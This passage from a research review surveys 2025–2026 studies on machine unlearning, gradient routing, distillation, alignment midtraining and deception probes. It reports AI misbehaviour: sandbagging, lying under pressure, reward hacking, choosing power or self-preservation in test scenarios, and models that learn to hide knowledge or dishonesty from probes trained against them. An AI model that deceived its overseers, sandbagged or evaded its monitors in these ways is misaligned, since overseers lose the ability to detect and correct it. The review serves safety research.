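Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of what unlearned language models retain, *Measure, Don't Optimize*. They audited 398 publicly released models that other researchers had made with eight unlearning methods and many settings. Each model had learned facts about fictitious authors from the TOFU benchmark and had then gone through unlearning for some of those authors. Because the authors are invented, no model could have learned about them in pretraining, and making a retain-only model takes little compute.

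Their score, J-Access, measures whether a forgotten author's name is still available inside a model that doesn't output it. The researchers ask questions that point to an author without giving the name, and exclude any question where the model outputs the name. For the rest, they take activations from the middle and later layers and estimate which words those activations make the model more likely to output. They do this with the Jacobian lens, a linear approximation of what the remaining layers do. A question counts as a hit if any piece of the author's name is among the top ten candidates at any layer and position checked.

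Let *A* be the share of these questions that are hits. The researchers calculate it for the unlearned model, the original model and the retain-only model on the same questions, then combine the three:

J-Access = (*A*(unlearned) − *A*(retain-only)) / (*A*(original) − *A*(retain-only))

A score of 0 means the name is no more available than in a model that never learned it, and a score of 1 means it is as available as before unlearning. Suppose that on 100 such questions the unlearned model has 66 hits, the original has 90 and the retain-only model has 10. The score is (66 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.70. Although the unlearned model never outputs the name, its hit count has fallen only 30% of the way from the original model's to the retain-only model's.

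That invented case is close to the typical result. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above the retain-only level. The difference was statistically significant for 73% of them. The table shows results for five of the eight methods.

| Method | Models above retain-only level | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 85% | 0.62 |
| NPO | 46% | 0.00 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 98% | 0.62 |
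| RMU | 83% | 0.88 |
| Training to reply "I don't know" | 100% | 1.00 |
| All eight methods | 85% | 0.69 |

Models trained to say "I don't know" unsurprisingly keep everything, since they have only learned a new reply. NPO looks much better than the other methods, but nearly half of the NPO models were still above the retain-only level. The medians also depend on which settings the model makers happened to try, and the choice of settings can evidently matter as much as the choice of method. RMU has one of the worst medians, yet Song and colleagues also describe RMU models that scored only 0.05 and recovered none of the tested facts after further training.

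To check that J-Access measures something real, the researchers compared it with an independent measure of deletion, obtained by moving activations from one model run to another and recording the effect. The two agreed fairly well, as higher J-Access scores tended to accompany shallower deletion (rank correlation −0.72). The signal also disappeared when the researchers tested similar authors the models had never learned about.

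### What the score can predict

Song and colleagues then gave a subset of the models the same further training and measured how much of the forgotten knowledge came back. Models with higher scores recovered in fewer steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The score correlated less strongly with the share of facts that returned, at 0.35 overall and only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual output tests for forgetting. The score is therefore least informative about the only models a developer would normally consider releasing.

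The score was nearly useless for predicting which facts would return. The version the researchers had committed to in advance had an AUROC of 0.504, where chance is 0.5, and the best alternative signal reached only 0.582. The researchers suggest that unlearning blocks a shared route by which the model retrieves its facts. If so, reopening the route could bring back many facts at once, and the traces of any single fact would barely help predict whether it returns. A good overall score would offer little reassurance to a developer worried about one particular dangerous fact.

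Since a low J-Access score goes with slower recovery, a developer might train the model to lower it. The researchers tried this by adding a penalty for J-Access during unlearning. The strongest penalty reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that later returned rose from 28% to 39%, and the independent measure of deletion hardly changed. The penalty had apparently made the knowledge harder for J-Access to detect without removing it. The experiment used only three training runs per setting, but it supports a general concern that an internal monitor may become unreliable once a model has been trained against it. This concern also applies to deception probes, which some researchers have trained models against.

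Facts about fictitious authors also differ greatly from dangerous science. The models learned these facts in a short burst of training, and little else in their knowledge depends on them. Knowledge of pathogens comes from many documents spread across pretraining and overlaps with ordinary biology, so it could be harder to delete. A list of names would also not be enough to detect it.

### The geometry of unfamiliar names

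Outside such benchmarks, researchers rarely have a retain-only model, because making one requires repeating the pretraining. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure that works without one. They took a question about a subject such as Harry Potter, replaced the name with an unfamiliar one, and subtracted the model's activations on the altered question from its activations on the original. The difference should mostly reflect what the model associates with the original name.

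In all ten language models tested, these differences pointed in similar directions across many questions about Harry Potter but scattered for TOFU's fictitious authors. This is relevant to the concern that a subject missing from pretraining has no clear direction for a probe to find. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Harry Potter is one fictional world while TOFU's authors are separate people, so their differences might scatter even in a model that knew them well. The measure also depends on particular names, and a monitor could still recognise that a conversation is about an author.

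Peleg and colleagues next applied five unlearning methods to three models. Methods that act mainly on the output left the geometry of the models' activations largely intact. After gradient ascent, one model's answers about the forgotten subjects no longer overlapped at all with the correct ones, yet the geometry had barely changed. RMU changed the geometry more but didn't erase it.

This is moderately good news for monitoring, since a probe that relied on the old pattern might keep working after unlearning. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants to confirm that the knowledge is gone. The correlations with recovery were around 0.5 in size, and their direction depended on how the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. More scattered activations were associated with less recovery in one kind of test and more recovery in two others, so no single measurement of the geometry could show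 that a model is safe.

### Harm to nearby knowledge

Unlearning can also remove harmless knowledge. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) wrote harmless questions using keywords from the forget set, leaving out any whose answers were in the forget set. They then had a language model grade the responses from 1 to 10.

Before RMU, none of the model's answers to the 105 questions in the biology test received the lowest grade. Afterwards, 45.7% did, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. The model could no longer explain how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, but its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%. In a separate test on drugs, weapons and similar topics, the share of answers with the lowest grade rose from zero to 75.2% after a form of gradient ascent and to 31.7% after a form of NPO. The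 RMU figure isn't directly comparable with these two because the forget sets and the models differed.

The researchers also trained another model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned model couldn't answer. After RMU, 98.7% of the questions it found received the lowest grade. The search kept only questions that had already produced a failure, so this figure shows that failures are easy to find but doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet one.

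Repairs only partly worked. Further training on the failed questions restored most of the answers but also brought back some of the harmful content. When Ko and colleagues instead added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, the harmful content did not return, but the search found new failures every time.

Ling and colleagues found a similar weakness by changing only the context. They put a question on a hazardous topic before an ordinary MMLU question and graded only the answer to the ordinary one. The original model scored 55.9%, while the RMU version scored 29.5%, hardly better than guessing. Without the hazardous question, the RMU version scored 56.5% on ordinary MMLU questions.

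They attribute the failure to RMU moving activations towards a random vector, far from anything the later layers normally handle. A harmless question that resembles the forbidden subject can end up there too. Their method instead moves activations towards nearby ones from harmless text. It removed about as much hazardous biology knowledge as RMU did, and the resulting model scored 42.2% on the questions with hazardous context, better than with RMU but well below the original model.

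Ling and colleagues then used the models from *Deep Ignorance* as a reference because the filtered version had never trained on the relevant biology. On 3,000 harmless questions with hazardous context, their method gave answers closer to those of the filtered and unfiltered models than the other unlearning methods did. They judged closeness on a two-dimensional map of answer probabilities, which can distort distances, so the result is suggestive at best.

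If RMU sends everything related to the forbidden subject to one unusual region, a probe could probably recognise the subject easily. But a student's question and an attacker's might both end up in that region, so the probe would have little to tell them apart by and would be another monitor that recognises only the subject. This is a guess because neither group of researchers trained a monitor on its unlearned models.

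It is also unclear whether filtering would do better on harmless questions. General knowledge scores can't show this, since they barely change under either RMU or O'Brien and colleagues' weaker filter. A fair comparison would require searching a filtered model for failures in the same way.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method meant to make knowledge easy to remove by controlling where the model stores it. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Here, the developer instead sets aside a small part of the network and blocks updates so that examples from the target subject mostly adjust only that part. After training, the developer deletes that part.

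Routing and filtering both need labels for the target text, but routing can also limit what the network outside its dedicated part learns from text that the labels miss. Once the dedicated part has learned something about the subject, it helps the model predict unlabelled text on that subject, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

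In one demonstration, researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations. Related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number, although the researchers had not routed them. Adding to that number made the model write about California.

Li and colleagues hoped that exposure to toxic text would give a model a cleaner direction for toxicity. Routing deliberately creates a clean direction, at least for a simple concept like this one. Cloud and colleagues suggest that developers could also use routing for monitoring, by raising an alarm whenever the dedicated part becomes strongly active, but they did not show that such an alarm would work on dangerous requests. The developer would also have to keep the dedicated part in the running model, where an attacker could still reach the knowledge it holds.

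A test of routing as a removal method used a small model trained on children's stories, with stories about trees and forests as the target. Routing removed more than filtering when only some of the target stories had labels, but filtering held up best against further training when all of them did. Routing also made the model somewhat worse at the stories it was supposed to keep.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced that drawback with an improved version of the method. Training on text labelled as the target changes only the dedicated weights. For some of the text the model should still learn from, the researchers switch those weights off, so the model learns to work without them. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology (about 4% of the text) as the target. For comparison, a weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict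 one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

As intended, the routed model predicted biology text worse than either filtered model at the same level of general ability. It took about 5% to 6% more computation to train than an ordinary model of the same general ability. It also kept some of the chemistry and medicine that the strict filter had removed.

Restoring the knowledge took about as much training after routing as after filtering. The routed model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 further training steps to match an ordinary model on biology text, while the weakly filtered model needed 325 and a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed only 50.

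The researchers measured the effect of missed labels in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, the model learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. That is a leak of about 0.7%, while a filter that missed the same text would let all of it through. The leak shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If the trend continues, routing could avoid the growing harm from leaks that Marosi and Antal's work suggests for filters. But a model with 64 million parameters is tiny, and dangerous text is far rarer in real data than biology is on Wikipedia.

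Routing produces both a complete model and one without the dedicated part from a single training run. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving the complete version to trusted users, such as medical researchers. They expect that the reduced version, like a filtered model, could use dangerous information from a document, so it would still need a monitor. They didn't test whether removing the dedicated part makes the remaining activations harder to read.

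### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Distillation trains one model to copy another model's outputs. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The Korean experiment suggested that it could also make unlearning last, because a new model that copied the right outputs didn't pick up the hidden knowledge.

In that experiment, the student copied a true retain-only model, which a developer wouldn't normally have. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated it with ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They used gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. In each case, the student regained the unwanted ability much more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Students did less well when the teacher's unlearning was poor, as with RMU on arithmetic.

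Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

student's starting weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *αβ* × random noise

When *α* is 0, the student is the unlearned model. As *α* approaches 1, less of the old model remains. The student then trains to copy the unlearned model's outputs until it has recovered its general ability. A higher *α* made the forgetting last longer, but the student needed more computation to recover. At the strongest setting, the forgetting was as durable as that from retraining on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% as much computation. It also needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, while a perfect filter would need a label for every document.

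Those results come from models with about 100 million parameters and from abilities that are easy to separate, such as Korean or multiplication. In Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, the method also slowed recovery on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, but it lowered MMLU scores by about 5%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that their student models trained too little, since the training text amounted to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data.

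Using distillation to make unlearning last may bring back the monitoring problem that filtering raises. An unlearned model often keeps much of its internal representation of the subject, which a probe can use. In distillation, a student model starts from random weights and learns from the unlearned model's outputs. Those outputs reveal little about the subject, so the student may end up more like a filtered model. Lee and colleagues measured general ability and how quickly the unwanted ability returned, but they didn't train probes on their students.

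## Deception: text about misbehaving AI, and probes that look for lies

Most of the filters discussed so far remove material that a user might ask for, but developers could also remove text about AI itself. Web data contains novels about rogue computers, research papers on models that cheat in tests, and arguments about whether AI will escape human control. A model that learns to predict this text may come to expect that AI systems lie and seek power, and may then act that way when a developer tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the developers' intentions.

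Removing text about misbehaving AI might therefore make a model more honest, but it might also leave the model without a clear concept of an AI that deceives people, which a probe for deception may need.

### Four models with different reading about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea with 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. The researchers took the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* and gave it new midtraining. For the filtered model, they used a keyword search to remove about 9% of the pretraining text, including most mentions of AI, favourable or not.

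Two other models were trained on all the ordinary text plus millions of documents that language models had written for the experiment, which made up about 1% of the training data. One set of these documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other showed them behaving well. Both included news articles, research papers and film summaries.

To compare the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions with the help of a language model. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned but would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook the researchers held back to test whether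 any effect spread to new topics.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after post-training. The last row is for a variant whose training data included the documents about misbehaving AI only during midtraining.

| Training data | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, main questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
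| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added late | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered base model was closer to having no preference than to preferring misbehaviour. The same is true of the model with misaligned documents throughout, at 51%. The filtered model preferred the aligned action, although its training data contained very little about how AI systems behave. This preference may have come from ordinary ideas about good conduct.

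Filtering looked worse on a personality test, where the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as manipulativeness and callousness. Its scores were also closer to what guessing would give. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. Post-training removed most of these differences.

The drop to 9% is large, but some of it may come from rehearsal, because the researchers wrote the extra documents to match the main questions. When they instead used fiction about kind and loyal AI characters, it helped much less. The 6% on held-out questions suggests the effect isn't limited to rehearsed situations, though both sets of questions cover similar themes.

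All these figures measure which of two written options a model prefers. Nobody observed the models deceiving anyone, and models this small couldn't carry out an elaborate deception. A stronger model can also easily identify the right answers. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model trying to hide its intentions could therefore pass this test easily.

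### What survived post-training

Every model then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table's post-trained figures come from tests where the developer's instructions also described the model as helpful, honest and harmless. Filtering still helped, but the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one shrank from 14 points to 6 on the main questions.

Surprisingly, the model that had read about misbehaving AI throughout its training finished at 21%, below both the unfiltered and the filtered model. Tice and colleagues connect this to Li and colleagues' finding that early exposure to toxic text makes toxicity easier to correct in post-training. Misbehaviour might similarly be easier to train out of a model that has a clear idea of what AI misbehaviour is.

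The held-out questions best support this explanation. On those, the unfiltered model and the model with misaligned documents both started at 40%, so a difference in starting points can't explain why post-training lowered the first to 31% and the second to 15%.

The variant trained on the documents late finished well above the unfiltered model, which seems to contradict the explanation, but it also started much higher. Post-training lowered its rate on the main questions by 25 points, compared with 30 for the model trained on the documents throughout, 11 for the unfiltered model and 3 for the filtered one. Both models trained on misaligned documents changed far more than the others, which fits the idea that exposure makes a model easier to correct. But a model that starts higher also has more room to fall, so the late variant is weaker evidence than the held-out comparison.

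When a model sees such text evidently matters, as well as whether it does, and a developer who added it near the end of training could make the finished model worse. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because each run cost about $35,000, so chance differences between runs might account for some of these results.

The effects lasted. After the researchers trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and programming examples, the rates were roughly the same as after post-training.

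### Larger models and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, a second copy on 230,000 documents about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the documents' effects.

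On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In a range of conversations, the two models with extra documents did about equally well, and both did better than the third. In tests that involved carrying out tasks, all three averaged about the same. So documents about good behaviour had no consistent advantage over documents about bad behaviour.

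OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document make alignment failures more prominent in the model's thinking, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently in later training. They too cite the toxicity experiments. But they warn that this prominence might also make a model better at recognising tests or harder to monitor. They didn't measure either effect.

That warning reverses the usual worry about filtering, since the text a developer keeps might weaken the monitor. Tice and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. Filtering out that narrow technical material might help monitoring even if filtering out everything about AI does not.

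Midtraining documents can also lose their influence after a little contrary fine-tuning. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a dispatcher's job, choosing crews for trading ships. They trained GLM-4.5-Air (roughly 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 2% of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

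In conversation, the two versions of the model showed about equal knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making a profit. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change. In a related experiment, Baines and colleagues found that another model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then chose profit.

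Other documents may work better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the specification the models were supposed to follow. They report that this substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agentic tests, where a model acts on its own. Baines and colleagues don't rule this out. In their experiments, midtraining helped most when later training demonstrated all of the desired rules, and much less when some rules were only described.

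### The argument for keeping text about misbehaviour

In public discussion of a draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, a critic accepted that filtering would probably reduce misbehaviour at first but argued that it could cause worse problems later. For example, a model that has never read about reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how training scores it instead of doing the task, may try it less often. But training runs are imperfect, and the model may eventually stumble on a trick and receive a reward for it.

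Background knowledge could affect what the model learns from that reward. A model trained on text about reward hacking may treat the trick as a quirk of a badly designed test. Without that context, a model may generalize more broadly, to what kind of system it is, and it is less likely to correct itself. The filter removes most discussion of which AI actions people consider acceptable, so the same problem could arise in many other situations.

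The researchers replied that they didn't expect to recommend filtering out text about AI. They were mainly concerned that a filtered model would reason much worse about AI, making it less useful for safety research and a poor adviser to policymakers and the public. They preferred to keep the text and add examples of good behaviour.

Their results support that preference. In models trained on the aligned documents, filtering lowered the final rate of misaligned choices only from 9% to 7%. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked about as well as adding them throughout, with a misalignment rate of 9% after post-training in both cases. A developer can therefore try adding the documents to an existing model, whereas filtering requires a new pretraining run. Training on the documents lowered average scores across seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

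One experiment comes close to testing the critic's argument. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave much more widely. Tice and colleagues trained their four main models on harmful medical, financial and sporting advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

The filtered model was therefore not consistently worse, though the argument might predict that it would be, and the model with aligned documents was not consistently better. The test isn't ideal because the bad advice concerned human affairs, which the filtered model had read plenty about. A better test would reward filtered and unfiltered models for exploiting a flawed scoring system, then check how far the misbehaviour spreads.

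### Looking for lies inside a model

A model that deceives people skilfully may show no sign of it in its answers, so researchers want to look for deception in its activations. Much recent work builds on a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025).

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train a linear probe to detect deception. The model processes a simple factual statement, such as one about blue whales, twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The version used in the paper leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the model's state rather than on whether the statement turns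 out to be true.

This simple training carried over surprisingly well to more realistic deception. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included a model hiding insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on a safety test (sandbagging). However, it sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. They may partly detect text that is merely related to deception, much as the harmfulness probes of Wang and colleagues reacted to alarming words.

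### One probe does not cover every lie

Natarajan and colleagues tested the approach on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. The standard probe averaged an AUROC of only 0.689. It scored 0.984 on one set where the model was explicitly instructed to lie, but 0.518 on sandbagging, barely better than chance. On one set from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, it scored 0.374, which means it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

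The wording of the training instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, far more than the choice of layer or facts. Replacing the standard instructions with ones about lying under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across the ten sets, while choosing the best-matched instructions for each set raised the average to 0.797. The researchers made that choice after seeing the results, so 0.797 is closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect.

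When they instead trained a separate probe on examples from each set, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations evidently contain a lot of usable information, but it is hard to find without examples of the particular kind of deception, and a developer is unlikely to have examples of a new or well-hidden kind. Some of those probes may also have relied on quirks of a single dataset.

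*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) helps explain how a probe can do worse than chance. In examples where a model always complies, whether a statement is true may coincide perfectly with something else, such as the answer the model is about to give. A probe trained only on these examples may learn to detect either one. When the model later lies, the two no longer coincide, and the probe's scores can reverse. In one set of tests, probes trained on compliant examples had AUROCs near zero at the final layer, while probes trained on both compliant and deceptive examples reached 1.000.

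Reversing the scores of a probe with an AUROC near zero would give an excellent detector, but a developer needs examples of that kind of deception to know that the scores need reversing. Studies of filtering are also harder to interpret, because a probe may do badly on a filtered model for either of two reasons. The model may lack the concept, or the probe may have learned the wrong one of two signals that happened to coincide in the probe's training data.

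Training a whole model to detect lies has the same problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to say whether they had just lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible reasons. A model may give a false explanation without hiding anything, because it has no access to the cause of its own answer. Some of the supposed lies may be automatic reactions to a cue, with no plan to mislead. And a model playing a role may represent different things as true within that role. The labels are also uncertain. About a quarter of them changed when a stronger model rechecked the examples, so a small effect of filtering on lie detection would be hard to measure.

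Asking a model whether it had lied worked better with a large model. Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without any fine-tuning. Most models did better when asked whether another AI had lied. A developer could therefore have a large, unfiltered model check a filtered model's transcripts, as long as they contain enough evidence of the lie.

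### When the lie is "I do not know"

Sometimes the transcript contains no evidence of a lie. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by language models, includes cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although other tests show that it does. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines these cases. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, denied knowing the answer in 125 of its 139 lies, often in exactly the same words as an honest denial. The benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12, where 0.5 is chance.

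Al Zami and colleagues tried to detect a model's knowledge rather than its lies. They took 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They followed every question with the same denial, written as the model's reply, then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. Because the replies are identical, the resulting direction should reflect whether the model knows the answer.

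On real replies with identical wording, this direction separated lies from honest denials in two models, separated them by a small margin in a third, and failed in a fourth. That is promising for such a hard case, but the detectors were too weak to rely on. With thresholds set to give false alarms on 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors compared caught as many as half of the lies on any model.

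Filtering has a clear advantage here. A model that never learned the answer to a hazardous question is honest when it says it doesn't know, so there is no lie for a probe to miss. Song and colleagues found that an unlearned model trained to reply "I don't know" may still hold the knowledge. A direction like this one might help a developer tell the two cases apart, although Al Zami and colleagues didn't test it on filtered or unlearned models.

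### Training against a lie detector

If a probe can detect dishonesty, a developer might use its score to train the model until the probe detects less of it. The model could then learn to hide its dishonesty from the probe and keep lying. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk, and some writers argue that developers should never train on signals from the tools they use to inspect a model. In the unlearning experiments, penalising traces of forgotten knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it.

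*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares two ways of training models against probes. When the probes stayed fixed, training soon brought their signal to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed, behaviour improved. On 100 prompts from MASK, the honesty score of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several linear probes together, without a loss of general ability. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers selected the training checkpoints with the highest honesty.

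They then trained new linear probes on the finished models to see whether dishonesty was still detectable. The new probes had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 on the original model. For harmfulness, tested on two other models, AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.89 before training and 0.85 to 0.90 after. Under these conditions, a developer who trained against a probe could still monitor the same property with a new one.

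The test was easy, however, because the researchers trained and tested the new probes on the same kind of instructed lies. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes almost always do well in that situation. A model's instructed lies might remain easy to detect even if its sandbagging or lies under pressure became harder to detect. The AUROC figures also don't show how well the new probes would do at a strict false-alarm rate.

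Models with better scores didn't always behave as intended, either. Those trained against harmfulness probes almost never refused openly. One treated a request for bomb-making instructions as a request for a recipe, and many other answers were garbled. The models trained for honesty did better, giving coherent answers that challenged false claims in the prompt.

This kind of training depends on a good probe. If filtering weakened a model's concept of deception, the developer would have less accurate monitoring and a poorer training signal.

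### An untested comparison

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained the same deception probes on filtered and unfiltered versions of a model, so the evidence on whether filtering makes deception harder to detect is indirect.

Language models often have a direction in their internal activations that separates true statements from false ones across many subjects. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that this direction forms because false statements tend to appear together in text. In a collection of annotated news articles, about 2% of the events with certain labels were marked as not having happened, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore better predict what comes next if it keeps track of whether a text has been truthful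 so far.

The researchers tested this with very small transformers. Each training example contained two statements, such as a country's capital followed by a person's nationality. With probability *ρ* both were true, and otherwise both answers were random. If there are many possible answers, keeping track of truth improves the model's prediction of the second answer by:

*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

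This is 1 bit when half of the examples are true, about 0.08 bits when 99% are, and zero when all are, so a model trained only on true examples gains nothing from learning to distinguish true examples from false ones.

Even so, the direction was hard to prevent. It formed in the main experiments, where 99% of the examples were true, and in the simplest version of the model it formed even when every example was true. But when the researchers let that simplest model also learn which earlier tokens to attend to, and trained it only on true examples, the model learned to ignore the first statement and could no longer handle false examples.

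If these results carry over to large models, removing every falsehood could damage the truth direction, but a filter that lets 1% through might not. Filtering text about AI is much less drastic. It leaves human lies in novels, court reports and political journalism, so a general sense of truth and falsehood would probably survive. More specific concepts, such as sandbagging, where an AI hides its abilities from the people testing it, are more likely to be weakened. Probes already struggle to detect sandbagging in ordinary models, so a further loss would matter. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't study filtering, and a truth direction wouldn't catch every deception, because a model can mislead people without saying anything false.

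Tice and colleagues have released their models, partly so that others can train probes on them. If reading about misbehaving AI gives a model a sharper concept of AI misbehaviour, probes should work best on the model that read about it throughout training and worst on the filtered one. Researchers would need to train probes with many different instructions on each model, because the wording of the instructions could easily outweigh any effect of filtering. They would also have to rely mostly on instructed lies, since models this small are capable of little other deception. Probes already detect instructed lies best, so the comparison could show no difference even if filtering makes subtler deception harder to detect.

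## Sycophancy and manipulation: traits that ordinary text teaches

Chatbots also mislead people by telling them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5. A model that can do the subtraction but answers 5 shows sycophantic agreement, and one that calls the user brilliant shows sycophantic praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also describes a less explicit form, social sycophancy, in which a model comforts the user, avoids direct advice or accepts a doubtful premise.

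Manipulation is influencing people in ways that bypass their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can weigh. A manipulator instead exploits biases or misrepresents information. By this definition, deception is one kind of manipulation, and an attempt to manipulate someone does some harm even if it fails.

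### No obvious documents to remove

A filter for dangerous biology can start from technical vocabulary, but flattery and persuasion have no such vocabulary. They appear in letters, adverts, novels, sermons and records of negotiations, and the same compliment can be sincere or manipulative depending on the conversation.

Labelling this material is also hard. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025), a person and a language model sorted persuasive messages by whether they appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. Their agreement was only 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A filter for manipulation would have to judge whether an appeal was fair, which is harder.

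Models seem to pick up some sycophancy before any post-training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. When users described themselves and gave an opinion, the base models sided with them 71% to 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The models may only be predicting text well, since a text that opens with someone's views often goes on to support them. The base models also abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers when a user objected, but some of those changes could be confusion, because base models often write badly formed replies.

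Each model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training (DPO or a similar method). Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. However, stronger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so preference training may have influenced the models earlier, through that data.

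### How harmless examples can teach agreement

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. The researchers asked the model factual questions it could answer, then challenged its answers. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

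The examples used for DPO don't look sycophantic. Of about 260,000 pairs of answers, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. Judging by these figures, training on the data should have discouraged sycophancy.

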